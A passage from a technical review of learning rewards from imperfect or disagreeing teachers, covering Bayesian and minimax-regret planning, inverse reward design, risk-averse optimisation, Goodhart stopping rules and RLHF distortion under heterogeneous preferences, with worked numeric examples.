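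Weaker experts can narrow down the reward considerably. In the three-option example at δ = 0.25, with weights that sum to 1, an optimal expert who chooses A shows that the first weight lies between 0.444 and 0.556. A second expert who chooses B and is known to lose at most 0.125 raises the lower end to 0.5, which halves the range. A weaker expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds nothing. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 1/(1 − γ) or more on an expert's loss also adds nothing, because no policy could lose more than that.

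Poiani and colleagues also study how much data the learner needs when it must estimate the experts' policies and the environment from samples. They prove that the problem is statistically harder than with a single expert. But if the weaker experts are close enough to optimal, sampling all states and actions equally often is still the best strategy in the worst case, up to minor factors.

Kim and colleagues' method does not need an optimal expert. It solves a linear programme for a reward and a value for each state. The constraints ensure that no action is worth more than the state it is taken in, and that each demonstrator's total reward falls short of the value at the start by no more than that demonstrator's limit.

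They prove two guarantees about the rewards that satisfy these constraints, provided the stated limits do not exclude the true reward. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy. That policy's regret under any remaining reward is then at most the difference between its behaviour and the mixture's, plus the mixture's average limit. This guarantee is useless if the teachers choose only B and C, because no mixture of them chooses A. The second guarantee covers such cases. It requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator has a nearly exact limit that rules it out.

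Kim and colleagues compare this with maximum-entropy IRL, using a precision for each demonstrator based on the stated limits, and with methods that learn from a ranking of the demonstrators. For each alternative, they construct data on which the learned reward stays wrong by a fixed amount even as the bound in the first guarantee shrinks to zero. Their own method still allows a constant reward, so the learner needs another rule to choose among the remaining rewards.

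A learner that uses limits on regret ignores how often teachers choose each option. One teacher who chooses C restricts the reward as much as a thousand who do, so the learner doesn't need many teachers or a known noise distribution. It does need accurate limits, and these are hard to get from a noise level. In the three-option example at σ = 1, the linear bound on expected regret is 2.26, and using it as the limit would rule out almost no rewards. The bound also covers only the average regret across teachers, so in other tasks an individual teacher's regret could exceed it.

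## Choosing a policy when the weights are known to be uncertain

Any estimate of the true reward weights is likely to contain some error. An agent that knows roughly how large its error is can plan differently from one that trusts its estimate completely. Researchers have proposed several rules for planning with this uncertainty, and the rules sometimes lead to different policies given the same information.

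For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe path with feature expectations (1, 0) and another path with (1.2, 1). The agent knows that the first weight is 1 but is unsure about the second. The safe path is therefore worth exactly 1, while the other path is worth 1.2 plus the second weight. The other path is better whenever that weight is above −0.2.

### Planning with the average weights

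A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and updates it with data to obtain a posterior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a Boltzmann-rational expert. They also prove a simple rule for acting on the posterior. A policy's feature expectations do not depend on the weights, so

E[w·μ(π)] = E[w]·μ(π)

The policy that is optimal for the posterior mean weights therefore has the highest expected reward. It also has the lowest expected regret, because the best achievable reward under each possible weight vector does not depend on the policy chosen.

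Planning with the mean weights can lead to a different choice than planning with the most probable weights. Suppose the second weight is 0.1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Its mean is −0.34, so the agent should take the safe path, because the other path is worth 0.86 on average. If the agent planned with the most probable value, 0.1, it would take the other path. Ramachandran and Amir likewise prefer the mean when the posterior has several peaks.

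Their theorem is slightly too broad. It covers the regrets from all states, combined by any p-norm, but it holds in general only if the regrets are summed or the starting distribution is fixed. Suppose rewards X and Y are equally likely and there are two states, each with its own choice. In the first state, option a loses 1 under X and option b loses 1.1 under Y. In the second, option c loses 1 under Y and option d loses 1.1 under X. Options a and c are best under the mean reward, but one of them loses 1 whichever reward is true, so the larger of the two losses is always 1. With a and d, both losses occur under X, so the larger loss is 1.1 under X and 0 under Y, an average of 0.55.

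Ramachandran and Amir find the posterior mean by averaging many sampled rewards. Their sampler moves through the space of rewards in small steps and computes a new policy only when the old one is no longer optimal. They tested the method on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect demonstrators, and its policies lost less reward than those from Ng and Russell's method.

Using the posterior mean often makes no difference to the policy. If the prior for each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and the estimate has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then

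posterior mean = estimate × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are the same for every weight, the agent shrinks all its estimates by the same factor, which leaves its choice unchanged. In the three-option example, the estimate (1.13, 0.87) leads to B. With τ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for both weights, the posterior mean is (0.904, 0.696), which still leads to B. But if σ is only 0.1 for the second weight, the posterior mean is about (0.904, 0.861), and the agent chooses A because it shrinks the less reliable first estimate more than the second.

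### Why the chosen policy looks better than it is

Shrinking all the weights equally doesn't change the policy, but it does change how much the agent expects to gain. An agent that uses its noisy estimates without correcting them will usually gain less than it expects. In the three-option example at σ = 1, each option's estimated value is correct on average, but the highest of the three estimates averages 3.04. The option the agent picks is worth only 1.78 on average, and even A is worth only 2.

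Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect for decisions in general. An overestimated option is more likely to look best, so the highest estimate tends to be too high. If three options are truly worth zero and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The effect weakens as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) attribute the wrong figures to an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 first reported, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%.

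Disappointment alone does no harm if the agent would have made the same choice anyway. It matters when someone compares the estimate with an alternative of known value. An alternative worth exactly 2.5 would usually look worse than the estimate of 3.04, even though it is better than A, B or C.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the bias by replacing the raw estimates with posterior means. If the prior is accurate, the posterior already accounts for the data that led the agent to its choice, so the chosen policy's expected value is right on average. A prior that is too wide shrinks the estimates too little and leaves part of the bias. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, credits Smith and Winkler with the term. It adds that an article on multilevel decision trees, published a year after theirs, also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

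### Rules that guard against bad outcomes

Planning with the mean treats an uncertain weight exactly like a known one. Other rules give extra importance to the possibility that the agent is wrong. In the table, a path's largest regret is the most the agent could lose by taking it instead of the better path.

| Rule | Assumed second weight | Safe path | Other path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | Mean 0 | 1 | 1.2 | Other |
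| Highest worst-case reward | Between −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.2 | Safe |
| Smallest largest regret | Between −1 and 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Other 60%, safe 40% |
| Highest average over the worst 10% | Standard normal | 1 | −0.55 | Safe |

The third rule, minimax regret, mixes the two paths. If the agent takes the other path with probability p, its largest regret is 0.8p when the weight is −1 and 1.2(1 − p) when the weight is 1. Both equal 0.48 at p = 0.6, so the rule chooses that probability. Always taking the same path risks a larger regret.

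The result depends on the ends of the range. If the second weight could be as high as 2, an agent using minimax regret would take the other path 73% of the time, while one using the worst-case rule would still take the safe path. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so an agent using either rule would first have to decide which weights are too improbable to consider.

The worst-case rule's choices also depend on where the features have their zero point, which is usually arbitrary (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017, *Inverse Reward Design*). Subtracting (1.2, 1) from both paths' features turns the safe path into (−0.2, −1) and the other path into (0, 0). For any weights, the difference in reward between the paths stays the same, but the safe path's worst case is now −1.2 and the other path's is 0, so the rule now picks the other path. Using the average over the worst 10% reverses the choice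 too. The choices made by expected reward and minimax regret don't change, because they depend only on differences in reward between policies.

### Finding the smallest largest regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compute minimax regret for tasks with many steps. They assume the reward lies in a known polytope and treat the problem as a game in which an adversary picks the reward after seeing the policy. Listing every possible reward and rival policy would take too long, so they add them one at a time.

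In the two-path example, the agent might start with the safe path. The adversary's best reply is a weight of 1, which gives a regret of 1.2. The agent adds this case to its list and switches to the other path, which has no regret in that case. The adversary replies with a weight of −1, for a regret of 0.8. With both cases on the list, the agent chooses the 60/40 mixture. No reply now gives a regret above 0.48, so the search ends.

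In each round, the agent's problem is an ordinary linear programme. The adversary's problem is much harder, because the adversary also has to choose a rival policy with a single action in each state. Regan and Boutilier relax the single-action requirement to save time, which changes the resulting minimax regret by well under 10% on average.

They use the answer to decide what to ask a person. Each question is whether the reward for one action in one state is above some number. They choose questions about rewards that are uncertain and that matter often, either to the program's own policy or to the adversary's. On 20 random tasks with 50 unknown rewards each, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, even though much of the uncertainty remained. The combined width of the reward ranges had fallen only to 67.8% of its original value, compared with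 15.6% when the program always halved the widest range.

In a larger test, a program allocated computing resources between two servers in a task with 900 combinations of state and action. Its regret fell almost to zero after it asked 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. A program that planned for the worst-case reward asked questions covering 68% of the combinations and did worse.

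Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers for later work. In their method, one wrong answer could exclude the true reward, as in the methods of Amin and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues.

Minimax regret could also complete the method that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2026, which gives the learner a set of rewards but no rule for choosing among them. Suppose the teachers in the three-option example choose only B and C, and the learner knows only that neither choice loses more than 0.5. If the weights sum to 1, the first weight lies between 0.389 and 0.611, and each of the three options is best for some weights in this range. A's largest regret over the range is 0.125, compared with 0.5 for both B and C. Minimax regret therefore selects A, which no teacher chose.

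### Treating stated weights as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with a designer who writes down weights that work well in a training environment. Those weights may be wrong in a new environment that the designer did not consider. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the stated weights as evidence about the true ones. If the stated weights ŵ produce behaviour with feature expectations μ̂ in the training environment, the method assumes that

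P(ŵ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·μ̂)

A designer is more likely to state weights that lead to behaviour with higher true reward in training, and β measures how reliable the designer is. The exact calculation compares the stated weights with every other set the designer could have stated. One approximation is to run maximum-entropy IRL as though the agent had seen β demonstrations with features μ̂.

If a feature never appears in training, its weight has no effect on the behaviour there, so the stated weight is no evidence of its true value. In the two-path example, suppose the designer gave the second feature a weight of zero because it never came up. An agent that takes that weight literally chooses the other path, worth 1.2. Inverse reward design leaves the weight as uncertain as it was under the prior. But if the prior has mean zero, an agent that plans with the mean still chooses the other path. Hadfield-Menell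 and colleagues therefore combine the inference with a worst-case rule.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grids of dirt, grass and targets. The training grids had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test grids. An agent that optimised the stated weights often drove through the lava, whereas one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In another version, two sensors agreed throughout training, but lava in the test looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Relying on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the agent using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognised.

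In the hardest tests, the agent had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The method still worked well when the designer's stated reward was a linear function of those numbers. Every method did much worse when the stated reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

In worst-case planning, choosing the worst weights separately at each step was more reliable than choosing one set for the whole trajectory. The researchers suspect this is because they had only a limited sample of weights, and a single sampled vector rarely captured the danger of every terrain. They also compared three reference points for zero reward, and the average features seen in training worked best. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), an extension of this work, describes the aim as choosing actions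 whose reward varies little across the sampled weights.

### Weighing the average against the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user decide how much caution to apply. Their method maximises

λ × expected reward + (1 − λ) × average reward over the worst cases

where λ is between 0 and 1. The average over the worst cases is known as conditional value at risk. At λ = 1 the agent plans with the posterior mean, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. In the two-path example with a standard normal weight and the worst 10% of cases, the agent takes the safe path unless λ is above about 0.89.

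Brown and colleagues represent the posterior by a sample of weight vectors and solve a linear programme for the best policy. They chose conditional value at risk over value at risk, the boundary of the worst cases, because the latter doesn't reflect how bad the cases beyond that boundary are and is computationally hard to optimise. They report solving tasks with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous tasks and unknown transition probabilities.

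One test was deciding when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Leaving them alone had a low average cost but a small risk of very high costs, which grew with the machine's age. An agent that planned with the mean never replaced anything. The most cautious agent always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so earlier. Intermediate settings of λ greatly reduced the worst losses while lowering expected reward slightly.

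The method can also measure each policy's reward relative to a demonstrator's. Brown and colleagues compared the two versions on a grid of red and white cells, where the demonstrator had visited only white cells. The cautious agent avoided red cells completely when it measured relative reward, but took a shortcut through one when it measured total reward. It did so because white cells might carry penalties too, and the shorter route crossed fewer cells. Both versions did better in the worst cases than maximum-entropy IRL.

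In the two-path example, the relative version would choose the other path if a demonstrator had taken it, because matching the demonstrator carries no risk of doing worse. This removes the arbitrary zero point but makes the cautious choice depend on the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is noisy, the agent could copy the demonstrator's mistake for the sake of safety.

### Stopping before the estimate is fully optimised

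An agent can also limit the damage from wrong weights by only partly optimising the reward they define. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* considers an agent that improves its policy in small steps under an estimated reward. The true reward often rises at first because the easy improvements increase both rewards. Once the policy reaches the boundary of the polytope, it has to move along that boundary, which can reduce the true reward even while the estimated reward keeps rising.

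The paper's remedy requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the estimated and true rewards. A step from one policy to another is certain to be no worse under every reward within that angle if

(gain in estimated reward) / (distance moved) ≥ sin θ × (length of the estimated reward vector)

The agent stops before the first step that fails this test. (The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, but Corollary 1 gives the correct rule.) If the gain per unit of distance keeps falling, as it does for steepest ascent, the stopping point has the best worst-case reward of any policy along the route.

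The paper measures distance by how often the agent takes each action in each state, but the argument also works for weights and feature expectations. Suppose an agent in the three-option example has the estimate (1.13, 0.87), which is 7.4° from the true weights, and starts by choosing A, B and C equally often. It first moves straight along the estimate until it reaches the side between A and B at about (1.01, 0.99), which raises its true reward from 1.83 to 1.998. The next step would follow that side to B. Per unit of distance, this step would increase the estimated reward by only 0.019 times the length of the estimate. That factor is far less than sin 7.4° = 0.129, so the agent stops. If it had continued to B, its true reward would have fallen to 1.75.

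If the true weights were instead 7.4° from the estimate on the side that favours B, the agent would lose more by stopping, about 0.33.

The researchers tested the rule on random tasks with randomly chosen pairs of true and estimated rewards. Under full optimisation, the true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented this every time, but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the task. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

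These tests gave the rule the correct angle, but a real agent would have to estimate it. If the estimate is too low, stopping may not help at all. A known noise level gives only a rough guide to the angle. For example, with 100 features, true weights of length 1 and σ = 0.1, the part of the error perpendicular to the true weights is typically about as long as the weights, so the angle is about 45°.

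### What caution costs

Caution makes an agent avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their agent would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the two-path example with a standard normal weight, always taking the safe path gives up 0.2 in expected reward. If the weight's mean were 1.5 instead, the other path would be worth 2.7 on average, but its worst 10% of cases would average 0.95, slightly less than the safe path's reward of 1. An agent that considered only those cases would still take the safe path and give up 1.7 in expected reward.

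If the reward already measures everything that matters and the posterior is accurate, an agent that avoids uncertainty can only lower its expected reward. The argument for caution is stronger when the posterior is doubtful. A mean of zero for an unfamiliar terrain implies that it is as likely to help as to harm, which is wrong for lava. With a prior mean of −1 for unfamiliar features, the other path would be worth 0.2 on average, and an agent planning with the mean would avoid it without any special rule. Brown and colleagues argue instead that the right amount of caution depends on the task, since a car risks far more from a strange object than a robot vacuum cleaner does from a strange floor pattern.

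Asking for information can be better than any of these rules, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. In the two-path example with a standard normal weight, the best expected reward without asking is 1.2. An agent that first learned whether the weight was above −0.2 would earn 1.51 on average. If the agent instead took whichever path a teacher chose, and the teacher's own second weight contained an error with σ = 1, it would still earn 1.39 on average.

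## When teachers' differences are not random error

The methods so far assume one vector of true weights, w*, with each teacher's weights scattered around it at random. The equation w_i = w* + η_i fits any population, because w* can be the average of everyone's weights and η_i the remainder. The substantive assumptions are that the teachers' η_i are independent, have no common direction, and are errors rather than real differences in what the teachers value.

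### A bias that all teachers share

Suppose every teacher's weights contain the same bias b as well as individual noise, so that w_i = w* + b + η_i. The average of many teachers' weights then approaches w* + b instead of w*. For a single weight with bias b_k, the mean squared error of the average is b_k² + σ²/n, and adding teachers reduces only the second term.

In the three-option example at δ = 0.25 and σ = 1, suppose that teachers overvalue the first feature by 0.3 and that a learner can average their weights directly. The learner chooses A, the best option, 14% of the time with one teacher, 41% with 25, 38% with 100 and 0.1% with 10,000. Adding teachers helps at first because their individual errors cancel. With a very large number of teachers, the learner is almost certain to choose B, because the averaged weights are close to the biased centre (1.3, 1), which lies just outside A's cone.

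Some shared biases do no harm. If teachers overvalue both features by 0.3, their weights centre on (1.3, 1.3), which points in the same direction as (1, 1). A bias shorter than the margin of 0.156 also leaves A as the best option at the centre of their weights.

The teachers' behaviour alone cannot reveal the bias, so a learner needs evidence from outside the group, such as measured results of following each option, or teachers known not to share the bias. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that teachers' values may not centre on a reasonable moral system. They ask users of the method to think about which applications are appropriate and who should serve as teachers, but their algorithms take both as given.

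### When teachers really disagree

Teachers may also differ because they want different things. Suppose there are two options, X and Y, and two groups of teachers:

| Option | Value to 60% of teachers | Value to 40% of teachers | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Y | −1 | 3 | 0.6 |

If all teachers choose what they prefer, 60% choose X. A learner that assumes Gaussian noise around a single centre, with σ = 1 in each option's value, infers that X is worth about 0.36 more than Y. X is actually worth 0.4 less than Y on average. Copying the teachers would lose less than planning with the inferred values, because the uniform mixture chooses Y 40% of the time and has an average value of 0.36.

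The population still fits the formula w_i = w* + η_i, with w* = (0.2, 0.6). The "errors" are (0.8, −1.6) for the majority and (−1.2, 2.4) for the minority, and they average to zero. But a learner that assumes independent Gaussian errors has the wrong noise distribution, because no teacher's weights are close to w* and the errors in the two weights always have opposite signs.

A choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. If the minority valued Y at 1.5 instead of 3, every teacher would choose as before, but Y's average value would be 0 and X would be better. Y is better only if the minority values it above 2, and no number of these choices can show whether it does.

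The average is one of several possible standards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that if comparisons are the only evidence, a single reward for everybody must be a weighted sum of people's rewards, plus a constant. Adding 10 to all of one person's rewards changes none of that person's choices, but it can change who counts as worst off, so comparisons cannot support a rule that maximises the lowest reward. The result does not determine the weights, which Shirali and colleagues regard as a social and political question. They use equal weights but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

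### A few bad demonstrations among good ones

In some datasets, most demonstrations are nearly optimal and a few are badly wrong. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) gives the example of taxi drivers, most of whom take efficient routes while a few are inexperienced or make detours to raise the fare.

Their method extends Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian approach by giving each observed action a reliability α between 0 and 1. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Suppose a driver takes a detour whose Q is 5 lower than that of the direct route. At α = 1 the model gives this choice a probability of 0.7%, so the observation is strong evidence for rewards that make the detour look better. At α = 0.1 the probability is 38%, and the observation has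 about 16 times less influence on the estimated difference in Q.

The learner must infer α, and without a restriction on α it could treat any action it failed to explain as unreliable. Zheng and colleagues write α as exp(−γ²) and give γ a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak favours full reliability for most actions, while the tails allow a few to have almost none. The algorithm alternates between estimating each action's reliability under the current rewards and re-estimating the rewards with less weight on unreliable actions.

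In simulated grids where 10% of trajectories were unreliable, this method recovered the rewards more accurately than the original Bayesian method or a version with a Gaussian prior. Zheng and colleagues also tested it on more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen. About 10% of the training trips were detours or trips without a passenger, and the method predicted ordinary trips with passengers better than the other two did. But the driver of an empty taxi is looking for a fare, not making a mistake. Discounting those trips made sense only because the researchers wanted to know how drivers choose routes with a passenger on board.

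The method needs most teachers to be reliable. In the three-option example at σ = 1, it would probably treat the few teachers who choose the best option as anomalies. Among the teachers choosing between X and Y, it would tend to discount the 40% who prefer Y.

### Preference learning from a mixed population

Chatbot developers face the same difficulty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to earn a high reward. The usual Bradley–Terry model treats everyone as one Boltzmann-rational agent choosing between two responses.

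In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is answering. They prove that with unlimited data, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each response wins. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, although it matters far more to the students who need it than the extra text does to everyone else.

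They also prove a result that supports pooling. Borda count ranks the options by average utility if the errors in different options' values are independent draws from the same distribution and small differences between the errors are possible. Noise in feature weights usually violates this condition because it makes the options' errors correlated. Borda count still succeeds in the three-option example, where a majority of teachers prefer A to either alternative in a direct comparison. Without some condition of this kind, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

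As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of utilities for each response. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. In one version of their model, the responses explained 53% of the variation in estimated utility, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. Another version, which scored each response by the low end of its range, ranked a harmful response above a safe one on 13% of trick prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. A wide range suggests that something is missing, but it could come from carelessness as easily as from a conflict of values.

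Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility this lack of information can cost. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a number β sets how reliably choices follow utilities. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

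(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The proof combines a minority that cares a great deal about one option with a majority that cares a little about the others. For instance, at β = 5, let 19.9% of users value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every pair of options then splits the users evenly, so the data do not distinguish a from the others. But a's average utility is 0.199 and that of every other option is 0.080, which is about 2.5 times lower.

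Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a random mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat on average, has the lowest possible distortion. RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large. It can grow exponentially with β when the trained model must stay close to the original, as it usually must in practice.

### What more information about each person adds

Shirali and colleagues show that even two answers from the same person help. Let p be a person's probability of preferring Y to X. Anonymous answers give only the average of p, while pairs of answers from the same person also give the average of p², and therefore the variance of p across people. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct the standard training objective, although the correction is approximate.

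They also consider a panel with one person of each type, all of whom answer every question. The odds of a unanimous vote for Y over a unanimous vote for X are the product of the individual odds. If each member follows the Bradley–Terry model, these odds depend on the sum of the members' utility differences. In the example of X and Y, a panel with three members from the majority and two from the minority would give Y only 46% of the individual votes, but unanimous panels would favour Y by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Only about one panel in 540 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and is certain to find the best one in the limit must ignore every split vote. They suggest learning a separate reward for each type and averaging the rewards.

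Both methods rely on people's mistakes to reveal how strong their preferences are, so a careless person with strong preferences would look almost indifferent.

Several papers from 2026 consider other kinds of data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that people gather evidence until they reach a decision boundary, so stronger preferences produce faster decisions. If everyone has the same boundary, choices and response times together determine the average preference of an anonymous population. The paper acknowledges that boundaries may differ in practice because some people may be more cautious than others. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how often each user must repeat a comparison before the data can rank language models by average utility. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026)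 cites a result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two responses cannot reveal how preferences vary across a population, which requires rankings of three or more.

Each teacher's trajectory may contain enough choices to sort the teachers into groups. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a 2011 method by Babes and colleagues that alternates between grouping trajectories and fitting a reward to each group. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also learns constraints that all the groups share. Such methods could separate the 60% from the 40%, but they would not determine how much each group should count, because the behaviour of perfectly consistent teachers does not reveal the scale of their reward weights.

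A system that knows each user's group can avoid part of the problem by giving different people different results. If each teacher received the option they preferred, the average value would be 1.8, three times the value of giving everyone Y. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to overlapping groups, such as age groups and parents. Its method keeps a mixture of responses for each group and gives each user a blend of their groups' mixtures. With enough data, the method guarantees every group the distortion bound that Gölz and colleagues proved to be the best possible, and a distortion close to 1 for any group whose members share a favourite response.

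Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Its distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. Optimising for the whole population therefore left some group worse off than a random choice would have. Separate treatment does not help when the same decision must apply to everyone, as with a law or a shared road.

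### Telling error from disagreement

Pooling is defensible when the differences are errors. If the majority is right that X is worth 1 and Y is worth −1 for everyone, the minority's strong preference for Y is a mistake, and a learner that gave it extra weight and chose Y would lose 2 relative to choosing X. If the groups want different things, choosing X loses only 0.4. Rawls's analogy supports pooling only where people would recognise their departures from the common rules as mistakes.

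Asking people the same question twice can help separate random error from stable differences between them. If everyone has the same preferences and chooses X with probability 0.6, two independent answers from the same person agree 52% of the time. If 60% of people always choose X and 40% always choose Y, each person's two answers always agree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) uses repeated answers and the option to abstain to separate sources of disagreement that anonymous two-way choices cannot distinguish. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some answers reflect no preference, so averaging them cannot recover one.

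Repeated choices do not show whether a teacher with noised weights is mistaken or has different values, because a teacher who consistently overvalues a feature repeats the same choice just as reliably as one who truly cares more about it. The distribution of weights across teachers can help distinguish the two. Two separate clusters with nobody near the average, as in the example of X and Y, are hard to explain as small independent errors around a common standard. A single cluster is less informative, because either such errors or smoothly varying tastes could produce it.

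Researchers could get more direct evidence by trying to correct the supposed errors. They could show teachers the consequences of their choices, give them time to reconsider, and ask again. This should shrink differences due to misjudgement but mostly preserve those due to values. A shared bias could survive this test if all the teachers misread the consequences in the same way, so some questions should have answers that researchers can check independently.
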